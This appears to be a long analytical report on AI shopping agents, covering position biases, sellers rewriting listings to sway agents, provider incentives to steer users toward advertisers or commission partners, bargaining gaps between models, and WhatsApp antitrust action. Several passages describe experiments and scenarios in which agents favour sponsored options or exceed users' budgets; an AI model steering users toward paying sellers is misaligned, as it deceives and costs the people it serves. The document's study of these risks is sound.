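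Wadi and Ma (2026) report results more favourable to agents in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, which compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with records of real shoppers. The models inspected more listings than people did, and a low rank had less effect on whether they looked at a product. They were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. Looking at a product and choosing it are different steps, so an agent may read much further down the page than a person would and still give too much weight to the order when it decides.

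Some agents receive offers from businesses instead of reading a list. In a simulated market, Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace study (2025) found that agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality (cited in Affonso, 2026, *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*). A caterer with quick software could therefore beat a better one that takes an hour to work out a price. This bias begins as an accident, but a provider that controls which offer arrives first could sell that position, and would then have a reason not to fix the bias.

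### How sellers and marketplaces exploit those habits

Sellers can try different descriptions and keep the one that sells best, even if they don't understand why a model chooses one product over another. Allouah and colleagues tested a single attempt of this kind by having a second AI model rewrite the description of one product out of eight, without inventing any features. They compared 200 purchases before the change with 200 after it.

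The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. In three quarters of the cases, the new text made no significant difference. The largest gain was 23.6 points, for a phone cover. A seller that tried 20 versions would probably do better than these averages. Some of this is ordinary good writing, because a clearer description can also help the buyer. The text becomes manipulative when it leads an agent to choose a product that suits its user less well.

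Affonso studies what happens when a marketplace and its sellers exploit an agent's biases at the same time. The simulation has one marketplace, six sellers of different quality and an AI agent that scores each product as

*α* × quality − *β* × price + bias

*α* and *β* are the weights the agent gives to quality and price. The bias term adds points for a good position, a badge or an enticing description. The marketplace chooses how much its ranking depends on quality and how much on what sellers pay, while sellers choose how much to pay and how aggressively to write their descriptions. The marketplace and sellers learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, without communicating.

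Affonso measures how well off consumers are as the quality of the product the agent buys minus its price. When only the marketplace learned, consumers were 27 percent worse off than in a fair market. When only the sellers learned, consumers were 9.6 percent better off, because the best sellers had the most money to spend on descriptions and the marketplace still ranked by quality. When both learned, consumers were 37.1 percent worse off, compared with the 17.4 percent loss expected from adding the two effects. The loss was larger because the marketplace had learned to sell the top positions, where the sellers' descriptions worked best.

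Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion", though the participants in the simulation make no agreement. The name matters because competition law usually looks for some form of coordination, and the simulation has none.

The simulation shows how incentives could lead to harm, but it doesn't measure any actual market, and its agent is a formula with fixed biases. Sellers' tactics helped consumers slightly when payment made up as much as 67 percent of the ranking, but hurt them badly at 100 percent. Affonso describes this change as sudden, but the simulation didn't test any share in between, so it could also be gradual.

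The model's bias toward products in certain positions caused most of the harm to consumers. With that bias alone, consumers lost 29.4 percent. When Affonso removed it but kept the sellers' manipulation, consumers gained about 10 percent. This suggests that a provider could reduce the harm simply by shuffling the products before its model reads them, so that no seller could buy a favoured position. The model would still prefer some positions, but products would land in them by chance. Running the choice several times with different orders would reduce the effect of chance, but would take more computing.

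Whether a provider makes its agent ignore paid positions depends on what else the provider sells. OpenAI earns nothing when Amazon sells a top position, so it has good reason to make ChatGPT ignore it. A company that runs both the agent and the marketplace would damage its own advertising business by doing the same.

### What ChatGPT and Gemini read before answering

Most of these experiments used shops or instructions that researchers had invented. The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, instead studied two commercial models, ChatGPT and Gemini, on the open web. Between 20 and 30 May 2026, it asked them 350 shopping questions, with 100 each about electronics, household appliances and transport, and 50 about hotels. For electronics and appliances, it added 200 follow-up questions asking for prices at French shops. It recorded which websites each model consulted and,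 where possible, which it cited.

ChatGPT's reading and its citations were very different:

| Website | First questions (350): consulted | First questions: cited | Follow-ups (200): consulted | Follow-ups: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 306 | 2 | 171 | 0 |
| Wikipedia | 112 | 7 | 53 | 0 |
| TechRadar, a technology review site | 80 | 27 | 29 | 0 |

ChatGPT credited shops much more often. On the follow-up questions, it consulted the French retailer Darty 68 times and cited it 52 times. These counts are more reliable than the authority's percentages for ChatGPT, because the authority divided some by 350 and others by 200. For example, two citations in 350 answers is 0.6 percent, but the authority published 1 percent. The test couldn't compare consultations with citations for Gemini, because its answers came without citations in the text.

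The gap is not evidence of steering, since ChatGPT may use Reddit to identify headphones people like and then cite a shop so the user can buy them. But the citations don't show the user why ChatGPT recommended those headphones. If a manufacturer had filled Reddit with fake praise, the user would have no reason to suspect it.

Commercial ties are another possible explanation. OpenAI signed a partnership with Reddit in May 2024. But Google made a similar deal the same year, and Reddit isn't among the ten sites Gemini consulted most, so a partnership alone doesn't explain the difference. For first questions, Gemini consulted YouTube, which Google owns, more than any other site. This is weak evidence of self-preferencing, because Gemini consulted the French retailer Cdiscount almost as often (66 times, compared with 68 for YouTube) and YouTube has many product reviews.

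Two other differences in how ChatGPT and Gemini searched probably affected their answers, though nobody paid for either. ChatGPT often turned a French question into an English search, which favours English-language reviewers over French ones. It also ran four searches for almost every question, while Gemini averaged 2.8 for first questions and more than six for follow-ups. Gemini consulted the price comparison site Idealo for 174 of the 200 follow-ups, and ChatGPT for only 32. Gemini may therefore be more likely than ChatGPT to find a small shop with low prices.

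The Autorité de la concurrence warns that the results have no statistical significance, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 306 to 2. The greater problem is that the test may not resemble real shopping. Software generated the questions, staff checked them, and the authority asked them through the interfaces that developers use. The ordinary Gemini website seems to draw on more of Google's own services, so the test may have missed some self-preferencing. The test also didn't check whether the recommendations were good or whether anyone had paid for them.

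### What the providers earn and what they promise

A provider's incentive to steer users depends on how it makes money. OpenAI relies on both subscriptions and advertising. In January 2026 it announced advertising tests on ChatGPT's free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan (PPC Land). Within six weeks the trial had reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue (Maier and colleagues). That is small compared with OpenAI's subscription revenue. It had more than 50 million subscribers by March, who would bring in $3 billion a year even if they paid only $5 a month on average. So far, then, OpenAI has much more to lose from annoyed subscribers than to gain from advertisers, though a trial is weak evidence of how large the advertising business could become.

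OpenAI's promise to keep the system that places advertisements separate from the one that writes answers would address the problem in the Mumbai experiment, since a model that isn't told who the sponsors are can't favour them because they are sponsors. But the separation would have to cover training too. If OpenAI later trained its models on which answers led to the most revenue, they could learn to favour advertisers without being given a list of them.

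*Google* also sells subscriptions, but advertising is its main business. In May 2025 it extended advertisements to the desktop version of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and by the end of that year it had extended them to eleven more countries. It also has more ways than OpenAI to profit from unsponsored recommendations, because it can send people to its own shopping, flight and hotel services. A rule that separated advertising from answers wouldn't affect its incentive to do so.

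Meta plans to charge a commission on sales through Muse. This gives it more reason to steer users than a subscription would, because it will earn money only when the user buys, and perhaps only from some sellers. Suppose partner shops pay 5 percent and others pay nothing, a difference of $5 on a $100 pair of headphones. If Muse counted a dollar of commission as much as a dollar of benefit to the user (a weight of 1), it would send the user to a partner unless the other shop's offer was at least $5 better. Meta has promised to keep Muse conversations away from its advertising systems. That limits how it uses personal data, but a commission can influence recommendations even if no advertiser receives that data.

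*Anthropic* has the weakest incentive of the four. It earns its money from subscriptions, business contracts and developers who pay for use, and in February 2026 it announced that Claude would stay ad-free. That promise does not by itself rule out commissions, which would matter if Claude began to do much of its users' shopping.

Amazon earns money from its shopping assistant by selling more goods. In late 2025 it credited Rufus, the predecessor of Alexa for Shopping, with about $10 billion in extra annual sales, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Amazon profits whether the assistant helps people find things they need or persuades them to buy things they don't, and the sales figure doesn't separate the two.

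### What would reveal deliberate steering

The experiments indicate that steering is not technically difficult. Models recommended sponsored flights that cost hundreds of dollars more. People were nearly three times as likely to choose a sponsored book when using a persuasive chatbot as when using a search page, and most did not notice the steering. But none of the experiments examined the instructions that OpenAI, Google or Meta give their agents, and none linked a payment from a real seller to a recommendation in a commercially available product. It is therefore unknown whether any of these companies deliberately steers its users.

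Researchers could test whether Meta's fee affects where Muse shops by recording where it buys common products now and repeating the test after the fee begins. Suppose Muse sends 50 percent of headphone orders to the participating shops before the fee begins and 60 percent afterward. Those shops might have cut their prices, so the researchers would also need to test an agent that takes no commission. If that agent's share of orders going to the same shops rose from 50 to 52 percent over the same period, lower prices could explain two points of Muse's ten-percentage-point increase, and Meta would have to explain the other eight. There might be an innocent explanation, such as shops with an agreement having better technical connections, so that fewer orders fail.

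ChatGPT would be harder to test. Researchers could compare answers on the free plan, where advertisements appear, with those on a plan that has none. But subscribers may get a more capable model, which would also change the recommendations. Researchers could also check whether ChatGPT recommends a brand more often in the weeks when the brand advertises. However, brands tend to advertise when they launch a new product, and reviews of that product could also lead ChatGPT to recommend the brand more often.

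Even a clear link between payments and recommendations wouldn't prove that anyone intended it. The marketplace in Affonso's simulation came to exploit the agent by trying different rankings and keeping those that earned the most, without any information about why they worked. A provider that tests a hundred versions of its agent and keeps the most profitable one could end up steering its users in the same way. To learn whether its managers knew, an investigator would need the company's records of what it tested and why it chose that version.

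## Whether better agents get their users better terms

Even if a provider never takes money from sellers and its agents serve only their users, two users could pay different prices for the same bicycle because one has an agent that bargains better. If providers reserve their best agents for people who pay more, poorer people could get worse terms even though nobody steers them toward particular sellers.

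### Anthropic's office marketplace

In December 2025 Anthropic let Claude trade employees' belongings for a week. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that 69 people in the San Francisco office took part, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents then bargained with each other in the office chat system without consulting anyone, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

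Anthropic ran the marketplace four times with the same people, and only one run led to real exchanges. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and nobody told them this.

In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Anthropic compared prices for 161 items that sold at least twice across the four runs and found that, for the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are about 12 or 13 percent of the average price, which was about $20. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. These estimates may be somewhat high, because the agents chose which deals to pursue and Opus may have found better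 opportunities.

Afterwards, the participants rated how fair each deal was from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. That difference could be chance, but 28 people are too few to rule out that they noticed something. But the participants could compare the results of all four runs, whereas an ordinary user whose agent sells a bike for $38 never learns that another agent would have got $65.

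### Stronger and weaker bargainers

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, was both buyer and seller, the buyer got 6.1 percent off the retail price. Against the same seller, three weaker models paid 1 to 2 percent more than DeepSeek-R1 had. When the weaker models were the sellers, they accepted 7 to 14 percent less.

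A weak agent cost a seller much more than it cost a buyer, so a small shop that uses a cheap agent may be at greater risk than its customers. Weak agents also broke their users' rules. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, exceeded the buyer's budget in about 12 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent or less for the stronger models.

These models are now old. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, tested 13 mostly newer ones against a computer program that bargained by fixed rules, so every model faced the same opponent. They measured how much of the *surplus* each model won, meaning the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. If a buyer would pay up to $300 for a desk and the seller would take $200, the surplus is $100. On average, the models would have won this much of it:

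| Model | Share of a $100 surplus |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $69 |
| Gemma-4-31B, which anyone can download | $64 |
| GPT-5.5 | $61 |
| GPT-4o-mini, an older small model | $19 |

The free model came within $5 of the best one and did better than one of OpenAI's leading models. But Zhang and colleagues let each model reason for as long as its settings allowed, and a free plan might not allow that much. The gaps between models also widened when the researchers used price histories from Amazon, because the stronger models made better use of a product's usual price.

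In Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models bargained with each other over wholesale contracts. When the seller used GPT-5.2, upgrading the buyer from the cheaper GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 raised the buyer's share of the surplus from 35.2 to 37.9 percent. When the seller used GPT-5-mini, the same upgrade raised it from 41.9 to 52.3 percent. A shopper who pays for a better agent may therefore gain little when buying from a large company with an equally good one, and much more when buying from a neighbour with a cheap one.

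Model strength did not fully determine the terms, though. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's best model in the test, kept only 27 percent of the surplus when it sold to other companies' best models, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48 percent. In *Used Car Salesbots* (2026), buyers got more than half of the surplus with all five models tested, even though the sellers knew more than they did. One possible explanation is that the sellers gave too much away.

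Being able to wait mattered more than having a better model. In the tests with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share was about 67 percent when delay hurt the seller and 26 percent when it hurt the buyer. Someone who has to find a flat by Friday is in the weaker position whichever agent they use. A user can tell an agent to bargain as if there were no hurry, but then has to live with the delay.

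In Liang and Xu's test, the oldest and weakest models agreed to a contract that lost one side money in 19.2 percent of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6 percent, and the best models never did. Users of cheap agents may still get slightly worse prices, but their agents are much less likely to accept a deal that loses money than they were two years ago.

### What an agent reveals about its user

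A more capable agent may not get its user better terms when the seller can work out how much the user would pay. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) tested how much a conversation between two agents reveals. A buyer's agent shopped for wireless headphones on behalf of one of six fictional people, from a graduate student to a serious audiophile. The researchers assigned each person a maximum price between $50 and $500 but gave the agent only a description of the person. Another model then read the conversation and guessed the maximum price.

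On average, the guess rose by $100 for every $100 increase in the true maximum. The guess was $88 for the student, whose maximum was $50, and $510 for the audiophile, whose maximum was $500. In a second group, where the agent got the maximum price and an order to keep it secret but no description of the person, the guess rose by only $21 for every $100.

Removing every mention of jobs, hobbies and possessions from the conversations made little difference, and the guess still rose by $93 for every $100. The student's agent was still recognizable because it raised concerns about a $40 difference between two pairs, and the audiophile's because it asked technical questions and didn't object to a price of $399.99. Alavi and Nozari argue that the leak results from the agent doing its job, because an agent that represents a careful shopper well will shop carefully. If they are right, an agent that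 represents its user better could also reveal more about them.

The experiment used one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for every role, and the sellers didn't use the guesses to change their prices. Real people's limits may also be harder to guess than those of six invented characters. If sellers did base prices on such guesses, the people who paid more would not always be rich. A family whose heating fails in January will also pay a lot for a new heater. Users could protect themselves by giving the agent a secret budget and little else, but they would then get less suitable recommendations, and an agent with a long memory may already have the information they withhold.

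### What more money buys

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish between having an agent at all, having a good one and having many. They think agents could divide people more than earlier technology did, because a person with a hundred agents has something closer to a staff than to a better tool, and because agents compete directly with each other. One person's better agent might make their neighbour's shopping more expensive, which a faster laptop doesn't do.

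ChatGPT's plans differ in all three respects. The prices below come from OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* and, for Plus, from i-SCOOP's *ChatGPT Work turns OpenAI's chatbot into an autonomous coworker*:

| Plan | Monthly price | Some of what it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | ChatGPT Work in the desktop app, with usage limits |
| Plus | $20 | ChatGPT Work on the web and on phones, and more advanced reasoning |
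| Pro 100 | $100 | Dots in some countries, and more usage |
| Pro 200 | $200 | More usage than Pro 100 |
| Pro 500 | $500 | The most usage, and the fastest mode |

About one in 18 of ChatGPT's weekly users paid for it in July 2026, according to i-SCOOP's figures, so having an agent at all is no longer mainly a question of money, at least for people with a computer. They still have to know what to ask for, and the agent has to work well in their language.

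The differences in quality are larger. The fastest mode costs $500 a month and uses the plan's allowance at eight times the standard rate. Speed could help someone book a restaurant table before others do, but it does little for someone buying a sofa.

The number of tasks an agent can do depends on the subscription's allowance, which the provider can change. In September OpenAI announced a lower allowance for Pro 200 at the same price. In October it cancelled the cut for existing subscribers and doubled the allowance of those already on the lower one, so a $200 subscription could buy twice as much agent work as the month before.

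Extra agents don't always help. Someone who wants a used car could have ten agents bargain with ten sellers at once. *Parallelism or Concession* (2026) shows mathematically that this helps only if all the negotiations must start before any seller answers. One agent does at least as well as ten if it can try the next seller at almost no cost as soon as the last one refuses. Having many agents matters more when there is a deadline, such as a sale that ends tonight.

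Whether a paid plan is worth its price depends on what the user buys. If a better agent saves $2.45 on each small purchase, as Opus did, a $20 subscription pays for itself after nine negotiated purchases a month. On a $20,000 car, overpaying by 2 percent, as Zhu and colleagues' weak buyers did, adds $400, which is four times the monthly price of Pro 100. Even someone on a modest income could subscribe for one month to buy a car, if they knew the agent made a difference.

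### The case that agents will narrow the gap

The experiments above mostly compare a good agent with a worse one. For a person who hates haggling, having a cheap agent rather than none may matter more. Suppose a confident buyer can talk $500 off the price of a car and a shy buyer gets nothing off. If a free agent gets the shy buyer $400 off and a premium agent gets the confident buyer $550 off, the confident buyer still saves more, but the gap falls from $500 to $150.

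In Project Deal, some participants told their agents to bargain hard, and others asked them to be nice to colleagues. After Anthropic accounted for the higher prices that aggressive sellers had asked for in their interviews, the hard bargainers did not get significantly better results. If that holds elsewhere, people who use agents lose little by being shy. However, a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which Anthropic cites, found that people's characteristics and the way they instruct their agents do affect the results. Project Deal was also a market among friendly colleagues, so its results may not apply to buying from a car dealer.

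Cheap agents are also improving quickly, and the delay between the expensive version and the cheap one has been short. In early 2025, Operator, OpenAI's first agent that could use a web browser, was available only on the $200 plan. BGR's *New ChatGPT Agent AI Is Now Available To Plus Users Worldwide* reports that Operator's successor reached the $20 plan that July. The Decoder's *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work* reports that a year later OpenAI put a newer agent in its desktop app for everyone, including free users. Some abilities still cost extra.

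Computing costs are low enough for providers to include good bargaining in cheap plans. OpenAI charges businesses $2 for every million tokens (pieces of words) that its GPT-6.1 Sol model reads and $10 for every million it writes. GPT-6.1 Terra costs half as much. A short negotiation that involves reading 20,000 tokens and writing 2,000 would cost 6 cents with Sol and 3 cents with Terra. A provider could therefore give free users the better model for an occasional large purchase at little expense, though it might prefer to keep that model as a reason to subscribe.

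Cheap agents have caught up by making fewer mistakes and understanding their users better, which benefits everyone. But when agents bargain over a fixed surplus, two that both improve may get the same results as before, like two chess players who both get better. A cheap agent's improvement then helps its user only if sellers' agents don't improve as fast.

Bargaining skill doesn't matter where prices are fixed. A supermarket charges everyone the same for milk, so a better agent can't get it cheaper there. Even in Alavi and Nozari's headphone shop, the seller could take at most 10 percent off the listed price, so a poor bargainer lost no more than $15 on a $150 pair. Most everyday purchases already have fixed prices, so the bargaining experiments apply more to cars, rent and second-hand goods than to groceries. A better agent could still find a cheaper shop or notice a hidden fee. And sellers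 may not want to keep fixed prices if agents make it easy to tell who would pay more.

Inequality between agents also has to be compared with existing inequality, since rich people have long had lawyers, brokers and assistants to bargain for them. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* leaves open whether unequal agents would be any worse.

### What would settle the question

Sharp and colleagues suggest tracking how many people use agents at each income level and in each region, and testing free and premium agents on the same tasks. Those figures would show who has which agent and how capable each one is, but not what people end up paying.

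Researchers could test whether better agents get their users better terms by randomly assigning people to a free agent, a premium agent or no agent, asking them to buy the same used laptop, and recording the prices. They would need real sellers, including companies with agents of their own, and participants with a wide range of incomes and bargaining experience. Comparing the prices that free and paying users get today wouldn't answer the question, because paying users are probably richer and may buy different things from different shops.

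Suppose people without an agent pay $500 on average, those with a free agent pay $470 and those with a premium agent pay $460. A free agent then provides three quarters of the benefit, and if most of the saving goes to people who used to bargain badly, agents are narrowing the gap between good and bad bargainers. If free users pay $495 instead, they get only an eighth of the benefit, and the rest is limited to people who can afford a subscription. Researchers would have to repeat the test every year to see whether the free agent was catching up.

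They would also have to track the prices that people without agents pay over time. If sellers raise their asking prices because they expect an agent to bargain, someone who shops alone could pay $530 for the same laptop. The trial would then make both agents look better, because it compares them with people who are worse off than before.

The people in Project Deal rated Haiku's deals as fair as Opus's, so asking users whether they got a good deal may not reveal differences between agents, even though it would take less work than the other methods.

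## Whether users can change provider

Someone whose agent sells their bike for too little can switch to another agent if they find out. A diner whose provider puts premium subscribers first can also switch. If switching is easy, a provider that treats its users badly will lose them, and it will lose the power over sellers that came from having those users.

The harder it is for users to leave a provider, the worse it can treat them without losing them. Suppose moving to a new agent takes three hours, which the user values at $20 an hour, or $60 in total. If the user expects to make 120 purchases over the next two years, moving is worthwhile only if the current agent costs them more than 50 cents extra per purchase. The provider could therefore take 49 cents each time and keep the user, even if the user knew exactly how much they were losing. If moving took ten minutes, the limit would be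 about 3 cents.

### What a user can take along

The preferences an agent has remembered are the easiest thing to move, at least as text. ChatGPT and Claude let users download their past conversations, and Gemini users can do the same through Takeout, Google's general export service. A download isn't much use unless the new agent can read it. Anthropic therefore gives new users a prompt to paste into their old assistant. The old assistant writes out what it remembers about them, and they paste the answer into Claude. In March 2026, Google introduced a similar tool for Gemini that also accepts a file of exported chats.

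A user who changes provider can easily carry over a preference such as "prefers aisle seats" in a written summary. But if an agent has learned from a dozen rejected hotels that its user dislikes busy streets, the summary may leave that out. European data protection law gives people a right to a machine-readable copy of data they provided to a company, but generally not of what the company inferred from it.

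*Purchase history* is also available outside the provider, because shops keep their own records and send receipts by email. A new agent with access to the user's inbox could reconstruct two years of shopping in a few minutes, though it would not learn which products the user considered and rejected. Even so, the Autorité de la concurrence found in July that stored histories make changing agents costly and difficult.

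Users who change provider have to reconnect each *linked account*, such as a calendar or airline account, because they can't export these connections as a file. Each service gives permission to one named company, so a new provider has to request its own. This is sensible security, but someone with 15 linked accounts who spends four minutes on each needs an hour to reconnect them. They should also cancel the old agent's permissions, which may otherwise continue. Some connections may be impossible to recreate, because a small provider may have no agreement with a shop that allows Muse.

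Stored payment details tie users to a provider less strongly, since anyone can type in a card number again. How easily users can switch also depends on who owns the wallet. Muse pays through Link, which belongs to Stripe, so a user could keep the same Link account with any other agent that accepts it. ChatGPT Wallet belongs to OpenAI, so someone who leaves OpenAI has to set up another wallet.

Standing instructions are harder to move to a new agent than they appear. A user can copy the words "reorder my contact lenses when I have two weeks' supply left", but the new agent also needs the date the last box arrived, the status of any current order and the amount it may spend without asking. The user can end up with two boxes if they forget to switch off the old instruction, or run out of lenses if they switch it off too early.

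Users can't transfer *integration with a phone or email service* to a new provider, because the owner of the phone's software decides what other companies' agents may do on the phone. Someone who prefers Claude to Gemini can install Claude on an Android phone, but can't give it abilities that Google reserves for its own assistant.

Export tools cannot transfer a user's trust in one agent to another. After 200 purchases without a mistake, a user can be 95 percent confident that the agent gets fewer than about 1.5 percent of them wrong. After ten flawless purchases by a new agent, the user can be equally confident only that its error rate is below about 26 percent. (The limit after *n* flawless purchases is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), if mistakes are independent and the user notices them.) Published tests could help a new agent earn trust faster. The old agent's record is also less informative than it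 seems, because the provider may have recently replaced the model.

Most of these obstacles are small for someone who only uses an agent to compare headphones, but they add up for someone who relies on one for most errands. The obstacles that are hardest to remove have little to do with exporting data.

### What the Google search case showed about defaults

Changing search engines is easy, because users have no history worth moving and can reach a rival by typing its address. Yet in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, partly by paying companies such as Apple and Samsung to make it the default. Google paid $26.3 billion for such placement in 2021.

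The evidence in the case suggests Google had good reason to pay. Bing handled about 80 percent of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, but only around 6 percent across the whole American market. Some of that gap exists because people who dislike Microsoft's defaults often install Chrome. But Google had projected that it would lose 60 to 80 percent of its searches on iPhones if Apple replaced it as the default.

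In an experiment by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025), making Google users choose actively between search engines raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. When the researchers paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep it afterwards. When they changed people's default to Bing, many never changed it back. So a screen that asks people to choose does little for those who stay with Google because they underestimate Bing, or for those who hardly notice which search engine they are using.

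In his September 2025 remedies decision, Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default placement, but he banned exclusive distribution contracts for both search and the Gemini app. Google had already begun paying Samsung to preinstall Gemini, so it was using the same tactic for AI assistants before the search case ended. In December 2025 Mehta limited default contracts to one year, including those for AI products. Google appealed in January 2026.

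The one-year limit lets OpenAI or Anthropic bid for a place on a phone each year, but it doesn't make the phone's owner any more likely to reconsider which agent to use. It also favours companies that can afford to bid, because a start-up with a slightly better agent would have to outbid Google for the default or persuade people to look for its agent themselves.

Defaults don't always decide which assistant people use. ChatGPT grew without default placement, and Copilot has failed to reach the top three despite being built into Windows and Office. A default seems to matter less when people can see that another product does something new. Defaults may come to matter more, because the Autorité de la concurrence observes that the performance of AI models is becoming more uniform. If agents come to seem interchangeable, as search engines do to most people, more users will probably keep whichever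 one came with their phone.

### How Meta closed WhatsApp to rival assistants

A company that owns a popular app can do more than give its own assistant the best position. Meta added Meta AI to WhatsApp in March 2025, and the Italian Competition Authority (2025) began investigating that July whether Meta was imposing the assistant on users. At that time, people could still use other assistants in WhatsApp by messaging them like any other contact. More than 50 million people had used ChatGPT this way, according to WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free*.

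The rival assistants depended on the WhatsApp Business API, which companies use to exchange messages with customers. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to exclude providers whose main service on WhatsApp was an AI assistant. Airlines and shops could still use AI to answer customers' questions (Law Society of Ireland, *Meta faces probe over WhatsApp AI policy*, 2025). The ban took full effect on 15 January 2026. OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity withdrew their assistants from WhatsApp.

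The Italian Competition Authority acted before the ban was complete. It widened its existing case in November and ordered Meta on 24 December to suspend the new terms while the investigation continued. It warned of "serious and irreparable harm to competition" in its press release on the order, *A576* (2025). The European Commission had opened its own case on 4 December, covering the European Economic Area (EEA) except Italy.

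Meta then replaced the ban with a fee, starting in Italy on 16 February. Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation* (2026) gives the price as about €0.057 for each reply an assistant sent. On 4 March, less than a month after the Commission announced that it intended to intervene, Meta extended the offer to the rest of the EEA. Fees ranged from €0.049 to €0.132 per message depending on the country, according to Dataconomy, and the offer was for 12 months.

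A fee of a few cents per reply could amount to a ban. An assistant that sends a user ten replies a day would owe Meta about €17 a month for that user at the Italian rate, roughly what OpenAI charges for ChatGPT Plus, and nearly €40 at the highest rate. Few free services could afford that. The fee wouldn't burden Meta AI in the same way, because any money it paid would stay within Meta.

On 15 April, the European Commission also took the preliminary view that the fee was in effect equivalent to the ban, and it extended its case to Italy in cooperation with the Italian authority (*Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*, 2026). Meta stopped charging on 13 May, which Hancock describes in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* as an offer of one free month.

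On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before October 2025. Interim measures require an apparent breach of competition law and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. According to *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta appeared to have been dominant in consumer messaging since at least January 2023 and to be abusing that position by shutting rivals out of a system built for other companies to use. The risk was urgent because the market was young enough for newcomers still to challenge large companies. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its annual turnover.

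Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, warned that without the interim measures the market could have "tipped" before the investigation ended. The measures last until the Commission finishes its investigation, or until June 2029 at the latest (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). The Commission had last used this power in 2019.

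Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and argued that it lets OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free. This complaint became stronger on 1 October 2026, when Meta began charging ordinary businesses for replies to customers, which had been free for every business since November 2024. A Spanish hotel now pays to answer a guest on WhatsApp, while OpenAI could reply for free under the order. However, the hotel doesn't compete with Meta, and Meta chose to start charging it after the Commission's order.

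EU law traditionally required a dominant company to share its facilities only when rivals couldn't compete without them, and ChatGPT plainly can compete without WhatsApp. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* examines this objection to opening WhatsApp, and also notes that the EU courts suspended a 2001 interim order against the data company IMS Health. But in February 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's highest court held that the strict test doesn't apply to a platform its owner built for other companies to use. The Commission describes the WhatsApp connection in almost the same words.

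The order quickly helped at least one small company. Poke, an assistant that people use by messaging it, said it would return to WhatsApp within days (Ferrari and Crofts, 2026, *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action*). Poke was willing to pay a reasonable charge but wanted it to be per user instead of per message. As of June, OpenAI and Microsoft had not confirmed that they would return. They can reach people through their own apps, so they need WhatsApp less than Poke does.

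Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May (2026). The Commission's full decision, published on 20 October, rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. As of December 2026, the order remains in force, and the appeal and the main investigation appear to be open.

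Outside Europe, Meta still decides. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) allows rival general-purpose assistants only where the law requires it. This was the position in mid-October:

| Where the user is | Rival assistants on WhatsApp | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| European Economic Area, including Italy | Allowed | None since 13 May |
| Brazil | Allowed | Charged per message |
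| Türkiye | Allowed | None |
| Everywhere else, including the United States and Britain | Not allowed | – |

In the United States and Britain, people can message Muse but not ChatGPT in WhatsApp. The European order doesn't change Meta AI's place in the app, so a European who wants a different assistant still has to find and add it.

The WhatsApp case is good evidence that a provider will use an app it owns to make rivals harder to reach. It is weaker evidence that this holds rivals back, because ChatGPT kept growing after it left WhatsApp. Companies like Poke had the most to lose because their users might never have installed a separate app.

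### How many people use more than one

More people seem to be using several chatbots, though from a low starting level. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in December 2025 that fewer than one in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users also visited another leading assistant, and that 9 percent of consumers paid for more than one of the main AI products. In March 2026 it estimated that about a fifth of ChatGPT's weekly users on the web also used Gemini in the same week. The estimates may not be strictly comparable, and both predate Muse and dots.

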